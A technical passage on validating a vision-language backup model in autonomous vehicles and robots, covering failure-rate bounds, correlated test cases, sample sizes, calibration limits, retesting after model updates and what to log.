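| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |

A rate below 1 percent still allows up to one failure per 1,000 driving hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day could then have 30 failures a day. That may be acceptable if each failure means a few seconds of needless slowing, but not if each one puts somebody in danger. For this reason, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* recommends measures that distinguish failures by severity.

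The 300 cases may also include few of the situations the developer installed the backup to handle. If only 6 involve an unfamiliar hazard and the system handles all 6 correctly, the results support a failure rate below 39 percent for such hazards. Simulation can supply more cases, but the resulting bound applies to failures in simulation.

Cases that resemble each other provide less evidence. If each group contains m cases and the correlation within a group is κ, the number of cases is worth only about

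n / (1 + (m − 1)κ)

independent ones. Suppose the 300 cases are ten calls in each of 30 encounters, with a correlation of 0.9. They are then worth about 33 cases, which supports a rate below roughly 9 percent. In Zhang's analysis of the RoboICL runs, 16,449 decisions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Comparing two versions of a system also takes many runs. If success rates are near 50 percent, the standard formula in Zhang's paper gives about 390 runs per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference, although Zhang's own rough figure is 200. Detecting a 15-point difference, such as 58 versus 43 percent, takes about 174 runs per version. Zhang had only 90, but used the same starting conditions across versions, which reduces the number needed.

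These tests are necessary even when the score is well calibrated. Wang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems*, proves a bound for a score that is always within ε of the true probability of a critical event. A trigger that fires when the score exceeds θ misses at most a fraction (θ + ε)/p of critical events, where p is now the fraction of inputs that are critical. If one input in 1,000 is critical, the bound guarantees that the trigger misses no more than 10 percent of them only if θ + ε is at most 0.0001. Nobody could realistically confirm such precise calibration for rare events, and a threshold that low could send a large share of ordinary inputs to the backup.

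### Retesting after an update

An update to either model changes the combined system. A new primary stack will have high uncertainty on different inputs, so the old threshold may no longer suit it and the VLM will receive different cases. A new VLM may answer differently, take longer or reply in a format that the software can't read. The 300 clean cases were for the old pair of models, so they don't automatically count as evidence for the new pair.

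After every update, the developer should repeat the replay and simulation tests. If the primary stack is new, the replay has to include recordings on which the old trigger did not fire, because the new one may. The developer should also compare the old and new versions case by case. If the old VLM was right on 80 of 100 triggered cases and the new one is right on 84, the new one may have corrected 14 errors and introduced 10. The developer should review those 10 even though the average improved. If the new combination of primary stack and VLM passes, it should first run for a while without any control over the robot or vehicle.

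The developer can guard against unannounced changes to a cloud model by requiring a fixed version in the contract and continuing to send the test images described earlier. Zhang suggests saving a model's responses so that others can repeat a measurement after the supplier changes the model. Saved responses only show how the old version behaved, so the developer still needs to test the new one.

Retesting requires detailed logs. For each triggered case, the vehicle should save:

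- the sensor data from before, during and after the call
- the primary stack's answer, its score and the threshold
- the exact images and question sent to the VLM, and its full reply
- the version of each model and of the software between them
- the times when the camera took the image, the vehicle sent the request, the reply arrived and the vehicle used it
- whether the override rule accepted the answer, and what the vehicle then did

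The last item can reveal faults that a count of calls would miss. In one of Zhang's first runs, a missing software setting kept the slow model's instructions from reaching the robot. The system still recorded the calls, but the arm behaved exactly as if it had no slow model.

The vehicle should save the same data for the random sample of confident inputs and for every safety driver takeover, whether or not the trigger fired. Regulators may require some of this data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group on vehicle data recorders has agreed to make visual images mandatory in its data table.
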